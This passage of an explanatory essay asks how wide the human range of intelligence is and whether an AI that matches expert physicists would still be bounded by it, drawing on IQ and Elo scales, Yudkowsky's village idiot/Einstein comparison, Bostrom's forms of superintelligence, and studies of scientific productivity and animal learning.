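# How wide is the range of human intelligence, and would a system that matches top experts still be bounded by it?

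## What the question asks and what it leaves open

The range of human intelligence is the distance in ability between ordinary people and the best human minds. Psychologists have long studied this range, and it now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers and their critics compare machines with humans, and the comparison means little unless they specify which humans. Suppose a company builds a system that does physics as well as a good professor. It solves the problems a professor solves, referees papers competently and sometimes finds a publishable result. How far is this system from Albert Einstein, and was Einstein himself anywhere near the limit of what a mind can do in physics?

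Researchers could in principle test whether a machine can match Einstein. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes giving a machine everything people knew before 1905 and seeing whether it arrives at special relativity on its own. Researchers could check its answer against Einstein's, but they have no known answers for testing abilities beyond his, and opinions differ on how far such abilities could extend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, drew Einstein and a "village idiot" almost side by side on a scale of intelligence that continued far to the right. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he recalls the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objecting that Einstein belonged far to the right. A professor-level system is a realistic prospect. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists a proof about the equations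 of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts among the products of recent AI systems.

### Range, space above and crossing time

People who argue about this subject tend to confuse three quantities. The human range is the distance between ordinary people and the best humans on a stated task or scale. The space above the human range is how much better than the best human a mind could be. The crossing time is how long machines take to get from ordinary to the best human performance on a task.

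Two invented contests show that the width of the human range doesn't determine how much room there is above it or how long a program would take to cross it. In a spelling contest of 100 words, an ordinary entrant gets 40 right and the champion gets 99. In an hour-long arithmetic contest, an ordinary entrant finishes 40 sums and the champion finishes 99. The human range is 59 points in both. But the highest possible spelling score is only one point above the champion's, while a cheap computer could finish billions of sums in the hour. The crossing times could also differ, since engineers might need forty years to get a program from 40 to 99 in one contest and an afternoon in the other.

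Some real tasks leave no room to do better than humans. A careful person never loses at tic-tac-toe, and as Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry on the concept, observes, even a superintelligence could not beat such a person by playing the game. Nobody knows the ceiling for physics. The usual argument for a high one is that humans are far smarter than other animals, so possible minds must cover a wide range, and it would be surprising if our species happened to sit at the top. The online essay *How Smart Are Humans?* sets out this argument, then describes a scenario in which it fails. If Anyone Builds It's *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies a book on AI risk, makes the more modest point that AI will meet limits and bottlenecks, but there is no reason for them to lie close to human ability. Neither argument relies on the gap between an average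 person and Einstein. Both are decent grounds for thinking that some room exists above human ability, but weak grounds for any view of how much.

The human range can only be called wide in comparison with something else. In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, judges the range large compared with the space below it and explicitly sets aside the space above. AI Impacts also separates two ways of measuring such distances, by performance on tasks people care about and by the effort it takes to build a machine that performs at a given level.

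Crossing times belong to the second measure. According to AI Impacts, chess programs took roughly forty years to go from a modest amateur's strength to the world champion's, although the brains of amateurs and champions are nearly alike. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a Slate Star Codex essay, presents this as a puzzle, because human minds look so similar that machines should cross the whole range quickly, yet in field after field they have taken decades. The unstated premise is that a small difference between two brains is also a small step for an engineer. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* disputes this premise with an extreme case. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's, and AI passed the dead person's level of performance years ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it was about to pass the living person's.

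### IQ, the general factor and Elo

Each of these quantities needs a scale, and IQ, the most familiar one, suits the purpose badly because a score is a rank within a population. Test-makers give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results and convert each rank into a number, so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15 on most tests. The standard deviation is the usual unit of spread. On a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 percent within two. Roughly one person in 44 therefore scores 130 or higher, about one in 740 scores 145 or higher, and about one in 32,000 scores 160 or higher.

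IQ ranks people, but it does not measure how much better a higher-ranked person thinks. An IQ of 150 does not mean 50% more intelligence than an IQ of 100, just as the order in which runners finish a race does not give their speeds. If everyone's ability doubled overnight and the test-makers recalibrated, the scores would stay the same. The ranking is also limited by the size of the population. First place among eight billion people corresponds to an IQ of about 195, and no human result could give meaning to a higher score. IQ therefore cannot show how wide the human range is in absolute terms or measure ability above it.

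Psychologists care about the rank because of the general factor, or *g*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when one tests vocabulary and the other involves rotating shapes in their heads. *g* is the statistical factor behind this pattern. To estimate it, psychologists use the correlations among many tests to compute the single number for each person that best accounts for what the tests share. This number summarizes differences among people and need not correspond to any one mechanism inside a person's head.

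It is doubtful that the IQ scale carries over to machines. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers treating an AI system that scores 130 as about as intelligent as a person who scores 130, but warns that ability may be distributed differently among machines than among people. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note that language models already beat the human average on IQ tests. They say this does not establish human-level general intelligence, because the test puzzles at best correlate with wider ability in humans.

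Chess has a better instrument. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength in which the gap between two players predicts the score between them, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91 points a game. With a gap of 800 points, the average rises to 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. AI Impacts puts a beginner at around 800 and a world champion at around 2800. With that 2,000-point gap, the beginner should score about one point in 100,000 games.

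Unlike IQ, Elo has no maximum. A program that scored ten points against the champion for every one it gave up would be rated 400 points higher, so the scale can measure performance above the human range, at least as far as machines have already reached. But Elo ratings are based only on who beats whom. A 400-point gap between two beginners predicts the same score as a 400-point gap between two masters, but the two gaps don't necessarily represent equal amounts of knowledge or equal work for a programmer. Elo also can't be used to rate physicists, because they don't play matches.

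### The argument in steps

The reasoning that links the human range to the prospects of an expert-level machine goes like this:

1. The greatest minds differ from ordinary people structurally, and not only in degree.
2. "Human level" therefore covers a wide territory.
3. A system that matches trained experts may therefore still fall below the best humans.
4. The best humans are still human.
5. A system that matches experts is therefore still bounded by human cognition.

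Step 1 is a factual claim that people can dispute with evidence about brains, genes and careers. Step 2 follows from it only if the structural difference makes a large difference to performance, since two brains could be organized differently and do physics about equally well. Step 2 could also be true without step 1, so refuting the structural claim would leave most of the argument in place. Human level would still cover a wide range if the best humans differed from others only in speed, memory and knowledge, as long as those differences were large enough.

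Step 3 needs a premise about where experts stand. Expert level is the performance of a trained specialist, and a top performer is one of the few best humans at a task. The two are easy to tell apart in chess, where a serious player rated 2200 should take about three points in a hundred games from a champion rated 2800. It is unclear whether the gap in physics is comparable. The common phrase "top experts" blurs the distinction, because a system that matches top performers is by definition already past step 3. A less explicit premise is that a machine's abilities come in the same proportions as a person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead expect superhuman capacity in some areas together with errors that few humans would make. Such a system could resemble a professor on average but not on any particular task.

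Step 4 is true by definition, but it is not enough to establish step 5. Matching experts on a set of tasks shows that the system does at least as well as they do on those tasks. Calling the system bounded puts an upper limit on everything it produces. That conclusion also requires that the tasks cover everything the system can do and that the tests could have registered a better performance. If a good professor can score full marks on an examination, it cannot distinguish the professor from Einstein, or Einstein from something more capable.

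### What "structural" and "bounded" mean

"Structural" has two senses, and step 1 could be true in one and false in the other. In the first sense, two minds differ structurally when they are built differently, with different parts or different connections between them. In the second, they differ structurally when one can do things the other could never do, however long it had. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild are built completely differently, yet both can multiply. Conversely, two people might have brains built the same way, one with slightly more working memory, and only that person might ever manage to hold a certain proof in mind. The difference in their brains is one of degree, but it changes what each person can do at all, unless pencil and paper make up for it.

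Physics students learn relativity every year, so the ability to understand it is not limited to a handful of people. A structural claim about Einstein, in the second sense, has to be that an able but ordinary physicist would never have discovered relativity, even with unlimited years, and nobody can test that.

A system is bounded by human cognition if the best humans could produce or understand everything it produces, given enough time and help. This bound is generous because it includes work that humans can understand but might not have produced. If a machine finds a proof that mathematicians would have missed for a thousand years, the proof is still within the bound as long as they can follow it line by line. But with unlimited time and paper, a patient person can also carry out by hand any computation that a computer can, so if blind rule-following counted, no computer program could ever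 exceed the bound. The definition is therefore meaningful only if the human has to grasp what the steps are for, and has to do so within roughly a working life or the life of a research community.

Whether "help" includes colleagues matters because comparing a machine with one human can give a very different result from comparing it with humanity as a whole. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists ways in which groups outdo their members. The most obvious is that a large accounting firm gets through more accounts than one accountant. A machine could surpass every living physicist individually and still achieve less than physicists collectively achieve in a decade. If help includes colleagues, being bounded by human cognition means being bounded by what people can do together, and a machine would have to go much further to exceed that bound than to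 beat Einstein.

### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

Standard definitions of a mind beyond ours differ on this point. Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace the idea to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, and date his definition to 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) describes a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Good compares the machine with even the cleverest individual, so his definition covers only machines above the top of the human range.

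The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used more than one standard for superintelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared it with the best human brains. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest," which leaves open whether the humans are average or exceptional. That hardly matters if the human range is narrow, but if it is wide, a machine could greatly exceed most people in nearly everything and still not equal the best. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom describes a machine that first reaches a human baseline, later equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and after that reaches "strong superintelligence," vastly beyond humanity's combined powers. Genewein and colleagues likewise set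 a collective standard, which is to outperform large organizations of humans.

Bostrom also distinguishes three forms that such a mind could take, summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and is strongest on tasks that divide into parts. The EA Forum glossary entry *Collective superintelligence* adds that its overall performance must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, and can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom explains quality by analogy with the differences between humans and other animals, and between people with and without a certain cognitive capability. The second analogy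 relies on a structural difference within the human species, and step 1 claims that genius is a difference of this kind.

Only the quality form clearly breaks the bound. A speed superintelligence stays within human cognition almost by definition, since a human with enough time could do whatever it does. It might still finish a century of physics in a week. Arbital makes a similar point about physical limits, noting that a supernova is not infinitely hot but a flame-retardant suit is still useless against it. The three forms differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the tasks each is good at itself, but he thinks any of them could eventually build the others, which gives them the same indirect reach. If he is right, a system whose own thoughts stay within human understanding could still build one that exceeds it.

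## The view that all human minds lie close together

In his lectures on AI, Yudkowsky often drew intelligence the way most people picture it, as a horizontal line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He then drew a second line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein, in that order, all near the left end, and nothing marked further right. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he says people picture the first line because they deal only with other humans, so the dullest and brightest humans become the two ends of their scale.

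Hofstadter saw the second drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right." Yudkowsky's essay gives none of Hofstadter's reasons and attributes the disagreement to culture. Yudkowsky had come across the idea of a Jupiter-sized computer at the age of twelve, and he expected to find something like that on the right of the line, though he admits that fiction is not evidence. He also quotes a remark by Carl Shulman, who studies advanced AI, that some academics seem to place a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot, an average human, a college professor, a "transhuman" and Einstein at even intervals. On that line, a machine that matches a professor is still two long steps short of Einstein.

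### One design with small differences

Yudkowsky's two lines have no units, but he uses distance on them to represent differences in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks the genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks." He thinks the village idiot's brain differs far more in design from a chimpanzee's than from Einstein's, and that a chimpanzee could not tell the two humans apart.

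Mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of the brain parts all humans share is weak evidence that human minds lie close together. Evolutionary biology provides better support. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) ask how there can be one human nature when every person has a different set of genes. They start from complex adaptations such as the eye, which have many interdependent parts that natural selection has organized to do a job. A complex adaptation needs many genes, and sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes in every generation. If the necessary genes varied substantially from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit a complete set. Selection therefore tends to make the design nearly uniform across the species.

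Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* illustrates this with numbers. Suppose a piece of mental machinery needs six genes, and one person in ten carries each gene, independently of the others. The chance that someone carries all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Even that person could not reliably pass the machinery on. If they have one copy of each gene and their partner has none, each child has a one in 64 chance of inheriting all six.

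Machinery of this kind has to accumulate one gene at a time. A gene that is useful only alongside a second gene has little advantage until the second has spread through most of the population. Then the first can spread too, and a third gene can come to depend on both. By the time dozens of genes support an adaptation, every member of the species has some version of it, except those in whom a mutation has disabled it. Yudkowsky compares people to birds, which all have wings, though some have slightly smoother feathers than others.

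Tooby and Cosmides use a car engine to show which differences can survive the shuffling of genes. The color of the radiator hose doesn't affect how the engine runs. A slightly better or worse part changes its performance a little. A radically different part stops the engine unless the other parts change to suit it, and chance mutations almost never supply all the matching changes at once. Inherited differences between people should therefore be mostly differences of degree. Stomachs vary in size and shape but share the same basic layout. Tooby and Cosmides expect mental machinery to vary in much the same way, and they find it implausible that different people have fundamentally different cognitive programs.

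Tooby and Cosmides explain the wide variation in human genes as a defense against disease. They compare it to three houses with the same floor plan, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites that eat the wooden house cannot spread to the other two, but people find the same rooms in all three. Similarly, variation in proteins could protect people from parasites without changing the design of their organs. If so, many genetic differences between Einstein and his neighbor would not be evidence that their minds had different designs.

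Yudkowsky suggests that Einstein may have had a dozen fairly common genetic variants, each the equivalent of "smoother feathers", that happened to work well together, and that he passed about half of them to each of his children. On this account, Einstein differed from other people in degree, which contradicts the claim that the greatest minds are built differently.

The argument describes a strong tendency, and readers of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* pointed out exceptions. One replied that a gene can spread when only 20 percent of the population has the gene it depends on, as long as it does no harm on its own. If the pair raises a carrier's number of offspring by 1 percent, the dependent gene still has an average advantage of 0.2 percent. The same reader mentioned species whose members take markedly different forms. Some genes are an advantage only while they are rare, so selection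 never makes them universal. Rare combinations also arise by chance. At odds of one in a million, about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would carry all six genes in Yudkowsky's example. Natural selection could not have refined a combination that rare, but some of its carriers might still think unusually well.

A more important limit is that the argument covers only what people inherit. In the discussion below his essay, Yudkowsky says the argument does not apply to human artifacts and ideas, because people can change many parts of those at once. Physicists learn their methods, so two people with the same inherited brain design may reason very differently.

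### Brains that evolved for other work

Even if all human minds lie close together on the scale of intelligence, that does not show how far the scale extends beyond them. Yudkowsky argues that it extends further because the human brain is poorly suited to science. He says humans evolved to hunt deer and then to argue over who deserved more of the meat, and he suspects that the arguing took most of the brainpower. He compares Einstein's achievement in doing physics with such a brain to building the fastest car ever made out of Jello, which would deserve a record but would be a poor guide to how fast cars can go.

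Yudkowsky's example is multiplying two three-digit numbers without pencil and paper. To multiply 437 by 286, a person has to work out 2,622, then 34,960, then 87,400, remember all three and add them to get 124,982. Yudkowsky notes that this takes full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing. A pocket calculator from the 1970s did it at once with a few thousand transistors. He also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person who sleeps eight hours a night has time for 5,760 insights a month, far more than anyone actually has.

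*Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online essay that repeats the comparison between Einstein and the village idiot, adds that human intelligence is physically constrained by how slowly neurons fire and by the need for a baby's skull to fit through the birth canal. These constraints don't apply to a computer, and they have nothing to do with how hard physics is, so it would be a coincidence if they had stopped human ability just below the highest level possible.

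These are good reasons to expect some space above the human range, but they don't show that it is vast. People can write down a short procedure for multiplication, and a machine that follows it wastes no effort. Nobody has a procedure for finding new laws of physics, so nobody knows how much of Einstein's effort went into working around a badly suited brain and how much the problem itself required. The figure of 5,760 is the number of five-minute intervals in a month's waking hours. It would measure lost insights only if another insight were always available without waiting for an experiment.

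*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that AI might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence might face the same wall. If every further step of foresight doubled the work, a machine a thousand times faster than a person would see only about ten steps further ahead. Bengio thought such a wall could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. He offered this as a hypothesis and said nobody could yet do better than an informed guess.

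### Three claims in one drawing

Bostrom took up the comparison in *Superintelligence*, suggesting that the step from the village idiot to Einstein is probably smaller than the step from Einstein to a superintelligence. According to Brundage, Bostrom used it to convey how great the advantages of digital minds could be, since engineers can copy them, edit them and give them more memory. In a passage collected on the quotation website organism.earth, he says that on a less human-centered view, a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds."

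In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) reads Bostrom as also inferring in the book that AI will take much longer to get from mouse to man than from an average man to Einstein. The drawing is now used to support three separate claims: that human brains share one design, that minds far above Einstein's are possible, and that machines will cross the human range quickly.

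Human brains could share a design whether the most intelligent possible mind was slightly or vastly above Einstein's level. If Bengio's wall stood just beyond that level, all human brains could still have the same parts in the same arrangement, but no mind could exist on the right-hand side of Yudkowsky's line. Humans could also differ enormously in design and still all fall far short of what a mind can do.

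A shared design does not imply that AI will cross the human range quickly, either. Davis accepts the comparison of Einstein, the village idiot and the mouse as "true and important," but denies that it shows how long each stage of AI development will take. He argues that researchers know less about the processes that made Einstein exceptional than about those all people share, because the exceptional ones are much rarer. Progress from the village idiot to Einstein could therefore be slow even if their brains differ little in design.

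The spacing of the points can also give opposite predictions. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for general readers, uses an imaginary scale on which a rat scores 10, a chimp 30, the village idiot 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. It notes that real IQ does not work this way. If machines gained the same number of points each year, they would take almost three times as long to get from the village idiot to Einstein (140 points) as from the rat to the village idiot (50 points). Yudkowsky's drawing puts the long gap below the village idiot instead. Crossing times read off either scale only reflect the spacing its author assumed.

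A more modest argument connects the drawing with speed. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, understood part of his argument to be about what observers notice. People may pay little attention while a machine improves from one level that looks stupid to another, then be startled when it passes through the human range, even though it has been improving at the same pace throughout. This would explain why progress might look sudden, but it gives no reason to think that the last part is easy.

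The case for a fast crossing of the human range has to rest on something else, usually the idea that AI systems will improve themselves. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, treats this as a separate matter. It discusses whether improvements in one ability will spread to others, and whether decades, months or hours will separate the first self-reinforcing improvements from superintelligence. Knowing that human brains are similar does not settle either question. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated how long machines would take to get from the village idiot's apparent level to Einstein's. That concession is compatible with his views that human brains share a design and that there is room above human intelligence.

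### A system that matches experts

People who hold this view think the professor's level on the scale of intelligence matters only to humans. The professor and Einstein are close together on that scale, and both are limited by slow neurons and small skulls. A machine has neither limitation, so matching a professor gives no reason to think it is near a limit of its own.

If a system matched Einstein at physics, we could infer little from that about its successors. When one human matches another at physics, we can infer a good deal about the rest of their minds, because both inherited the same machinery. The universality argument applies to species that reproduce sexually, so it does not cover computer programs. A program could write a professor's papers with a design that has little in common with the professor's brain. Its engineers could also replace many parts at once for the next version,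 which natural selection can hardly ever do. They could keep everything that worked, whereas Einstein's children each inherited a reshuffled half of his genes.

On this view, a professor-level machine is far below what is possible, but it doesn't follow that the next version will be much better or that anyone knows how to improve it. According to Davis, Bostrom thought that a machine with human intelligence could become superintelligent just by getting faster and bigger. Davis replies that extra speed only saves time. In the *Superintelligence 6* discussion, one participant doubted that easy improvements would still be available once a machine reached human level. The participant argued that a machine that could read very fast and learn from the internet would probably have done so already, and that its makers would already have bought more hardware if it was cheap and helpful.

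### Close in design but far apart in performance

The view is weakest where it infers similar abilities from similar brains. A champion marathon runner and an office worker who jogs at weekends have the same basic anatomy, but the champion finishes in about two hours and the office worker might need four and a half. The champion is a little more than twice as good when measured by speed, but the gap is far larger when measured by races won, because the office worker will never win one.

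The same happens with minds. On a scale of new results in physics, the village idiot and the chimpanzee both score zero and Einstein is far to the right, where Hofstadter wanted him. Tooby and Cosmides' account permits this, because the small differences they allow between people include ones that improve or degrade performance, and they don't claim that a small difference in a part must have a small effect. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a reply to the universality argument, takes a related point from a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment, but argue that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects.

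Damage can produce large differences in performance without any difference in design. AI Impacts describes a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, although some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others can barely crawl. A slow car might only have a broken fuel tank, which its owner could fix in an afternoon. Someone building a first car from nothing could need two centuries to cover the same range of speeds, because they would start with almost none of the design work that the broken car already contains. Similarly, an impaired human brain has nearly everything that evolution built into an unimpaired one, while a machine that performs at the impaired person's level may have very little of it. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation among people, human ability would vary widely no matter how hard it was to design a better mind.

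The example of the rocket cars seriously weakens the argument that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are alike. It is consistent with human brains sharing a design, since the broken car and the fast one also share a design. It doesn't show how much faster a car with a different design could go.

A defender of this view has a good answer to the example of the runners. Counting great discoveries favors Einstein arbitrarily. If we count how many times someone has discovered general relativity, he scores one and every physicist who learned it from him scores zero, including any who could have discovered it in his place. A fairer scale would cover everything a mind does. The village idiot recognizes faces, speaks in sentences and guesses what other people want, and these things seem simple only because people do them without effort. Tooby and Cosmides point out that AI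 researchers discovered how complicated a program has to be just to move half a dozen blocks around a small area. On the fairer scale, the village idiot and Einstein are close in performance as well as in design, and the chimpanzee is far behind both.

That answer defends the drawing as a picture of minds in general, but it is less useful to the company with the professor-level machine. The company wants to know how much better the machine could become at physics, and Einstein's ability to recognize faces is irrelevant to that. On a scale that counts every human ability, the difference between a good professor and Einstein almost disappears, even if the professor could only check a theory of relativity and Einstein could find one.

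## The view that genius lies far from ordinary ability

People who agree with Hofstadter that Einstein belongs far to the right often begin with what physicists said about John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory, the atomic bomb and early computers. Clay Blair's obituary in Life magazine in February 1957 quoted Hans Bethe as saying he had sometimes wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's pointed to a species superior to man. In a 1966 documentary, Edward Teller recalled von Neumann talking to Teller's three-year-old son as an equal, and wondered whether von Neumann talked to everyone else the same way. Eugene Wigner, who had known von Neumann since their schooldays in Budapest, wrote in his 1992 memoirs that he had also known Planck, Heisenberg, Dirac and Einstein, and that none of them had a mind as quick and acute.

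Few people were better placed to judge von Neumann than Bethe, Wigner and Teller. Bethe and Wigner won Nobel Prizes, Teller was a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, and all three knew von Neumann's work closely. They were also comparing him with people like themselves. If the gap was obvious to them, the gap between von Neumann and an average person should be even larger.

None of them could say how large it was, though, and much of what impressed people was speed. The mathematician Paul Halmos, once von Neumann's assistant, retold a famous story in *The Legend of John von Neumann* (1973). Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride toward each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet, and the puzzle is to find how far the fly travels. You can add up its trips, which are 12 miles, 2.4 miles, 0.48 miles and so on forever, but it's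 quicker to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Von Neumann answers at once, and when someone says he must know the trick, he replies that he simply added up the series. A student with a pencil could do the same in a few minutes, so the difference is one of degree.

Wigner thought genius involved more than quickness. He thought Einstein's mind was more penetrating and original than von Neumann's, and that von Neumann never produced anything as original as relativity.

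Mark Kac, another mathematician, claimed more directly that some geniuses differ from the rest of us in kind. In his autobiography, *Enigmas of Chance* (1985), he distinguished ordinary geniuses, whom we could equal if we were many times better, from "magicians," whose way of thinking remains a mystery even after we understand what they have done. His example of a magician was the physicist Richard Feynman. Halmos drew a similar distinction. Although people cite von Neumann most often as evidence that genius differs in kind, Halmos, a close colleague, considered him an ordinary genius who was like the rest of us but very much more so.

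In 1905 Albert Einstein, a 26-year-old patent examiner in Bern with no university post, published the idea that light comes in packets, an explanation of how particles jiggle in water, special relativity, and the equivalence of mass and energy. Other physicists were close behind him on some of this. Marian Smoluchowski published his own theory of the jiggling in 1906, and Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics of special relativity. Einstein was much further ahead on light. When Max Planck and three colleagues proposed him for the Prussian Academy in 1913, they still asked its members not to hold the idea of light packets against him.

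Einstein's 1905 papers show that hardly anyone alive then could match his output that year. The remarks of von Neumann's friends show that he was faster than other excellent scientists on problems they all understood. Neither is much evidence about the cause. The friends made their remarks when von Neumann was already famous, some of them in mourning and at least one as a joke, and nobody has collected similar remarks about quick young mathematicians who achieved little.

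### Counting papers, points and patents

William Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for the transistor and later became notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he measured scientists' productivity by their number of publications. He found that some individuals create new science at least fifty times as fast as others, and noted that people differ much less in how fast they run a mile or how many words they can speak in a minute.

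Shockley also found that the logarithm of the publication rate follows a bell-shaped curve, although the rate itself does not. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies output by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number of papers. A factor of about 2.66 would produce his ratio of about fifty, because someone two standard deviations above the average would publish 2.66⁴ times as much as someone two standard deviations below it.

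Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, followed up this work on large laboratories in government, industry and universities. In a typical case, more than a third of the professional staff published nothing in four years, and a very small fraction wrote a large fraction of the papers.

Luck alone could explain why so many scientists published nothing. In a laboratory where everyone is equally able and averages one paper every four years, with papers arriving at random, about 37 percent of the staff would publish nothing in any given four years. But luck alone could not concentrate the papers so heavily, because the most prolific 8 percent in this laboratory would write only about 26 percent of them. Something else must separate prolific scientists from the rest. It could be ability, but it could also be a good topic, a team of assistants, or a job doing research rather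 than maintaining equipment.

Examinations remove most of those complications. AI Impacts cites the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates with twelve problems worth ten points each. In one year, a third of the entrants scored zero and one person scored 100. Most entrants are already good at mathematics, so an average person would be further behind than the results suggest. But a score of zero means only that an entrant made no real progress on twelve very hard problems. On an easier paper, the same entrant might have scored 60 and the top scorer 100.

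A test can also hide differences by being too easy. Bright twelve-year-olds tend to get nearly everything right on tests for their age, so the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, gave them the SAT, a college admissions test for students about five years older. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2008) studied 1,586 people from the top 1 percent who took the SAT's mathematics section by the age of 13, and followed them for more than 25 years afterward. Because high scorers stay in school longer, they grouped people by highest degree. Within each group (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), the proportion who had a patent or a scientific publication rose with the childhood score.

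This is good evidence against the idea that extra ability stops mattering once someone is clever enough. It also shows how much variation there is within the top 1 percent, which runs from an IQ of about 135 to about 195, most of the distance between the average person and the highest rank in the world. But the study counts all patents equally, however important the invention, so it can't show how much better the highest scorers were. Ability may also not explain the whole difference, because children who do brilliantly on the SAT at twelve may love mathematics more and get more encouragement.

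Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis, who study management, examined a much larger set of data in *The Best and the Rest* (2012). It covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples, and they concluded that individual performance follows a power law instead of a bell curve. Under a power law, every doubling of output cuts the number of people who reach it by the same factor. If a quarter of the singers with ten hits get to twenty, a quarter of those with twenty get to forty. A bell curve thins out much faster, so under it almost no one would do ten times as well as a typical colleague.

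James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett (2014) replied that the choice of measure helps to produce this shape. Most people have few or no awards or articles in leading journals, and nobody can have fewer than zero, so a count of them will be lopsided even if ability is not. Success also makes further success easier, since a singer with a hit gets better songs and more airtime. Aguinis (2015) reported that jobs with a low ceiling on output have a smaller proportion of stars. A brilliant worker on an assembly line can't finish more cars than the line delivers. If the same person would stand out in one job but produce an average amount in another, the spread of output depends on the job as well as the people in it.

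The claim that the best programmers are ten times as productive as the rest goes back to an experiment that Sackman, Erikson and Grant published in 1968, in which twelve experienced programmers solved the same problems. On one problem, the slowest took 170 hours to debug the program and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28 to 1. But some of the programmers worked at interactive terminals while others had to hand in their programs and wait for results, so the ratio partly reflected differences in equipment. Lutz Prechelt, a computer scientist who reanalyzed the figures in 1999 alongside data from many other experiments, called the ratio incorrect and misleading. Comparing the slowest person with the fastest also means that one person's bad week can determine the result. When researchers compare slower and faster groups instead, the faster group is usually only a few times as fast.

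AI Impacts suggests that ratios like these put genius many times further from mediocre ability than mediocre ability is from the lowest. It also admits that nobody knows how common such ratios are, or how much they reflect general ability rather than learning, character or a mixture of separate skills. The ratios therefore show that achievement is extremely unequal in some fields, but not how unequal the achievers' minds are.

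### The same task for monkeys and people

One way to avoid the peculiarities of careers is to give humans and other animals the same simple task. In an oddity task, the subject sees three objects and has to pick the odd one out. In the harder version, dimension-abstracted oddity, the two matching objects are not identical. If the objects are a red cube, a red ball and a blue cone of the same size, the cone is the odd one out because all three shapes differ but the other two objects share a color. The objects keep changing, so the subject has to learn the rule and can't just memorize the answer.

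*Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (Thomas and Frost, 1983) reports that apes needed 530 to 640 trials to learn this version in Irwin Bernstein's 1961 study, while monkeys needed 940 to 2,060. In 1968, Strong, Drash and Hedges confirmed that both apes and monkeys could learn it, and also tested humans. People who cite the 1968 study as evidence of a wide human range report 1,470 trials for monkeys, 1,310 for chimpanzees, 760 for children aged four to six, and 138 for the best group of humans.

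On those figures, the best humans needed 622 fewer trials than the young children, who needed 710 fewer than the monkeys. These gaps are about the same size, but the human gap is much larger as a ratio. The children took 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans, while the monkeys took only 1.9 times as many as the children. However, the gap between the children and the best humans is not the human range, because the children were of kindergarten age, not ordinary adults, and most of them would have caught up as they grew older. The comparison therefore supports Hofstadter less strongly than it appears to.

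Trial counts also depend heavily on how the experimenter runs the task. Noble and Thomas (1985), in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in humans*, gave each of 60 college students one of six versions, three of simple oddity and three of the harder DAO task. The median number of trials needed ranged from 9 to 23.5 across the versions. Nine was the minimum, because students had to get nine right out of ten, and 22 of the 60 needed only nine.

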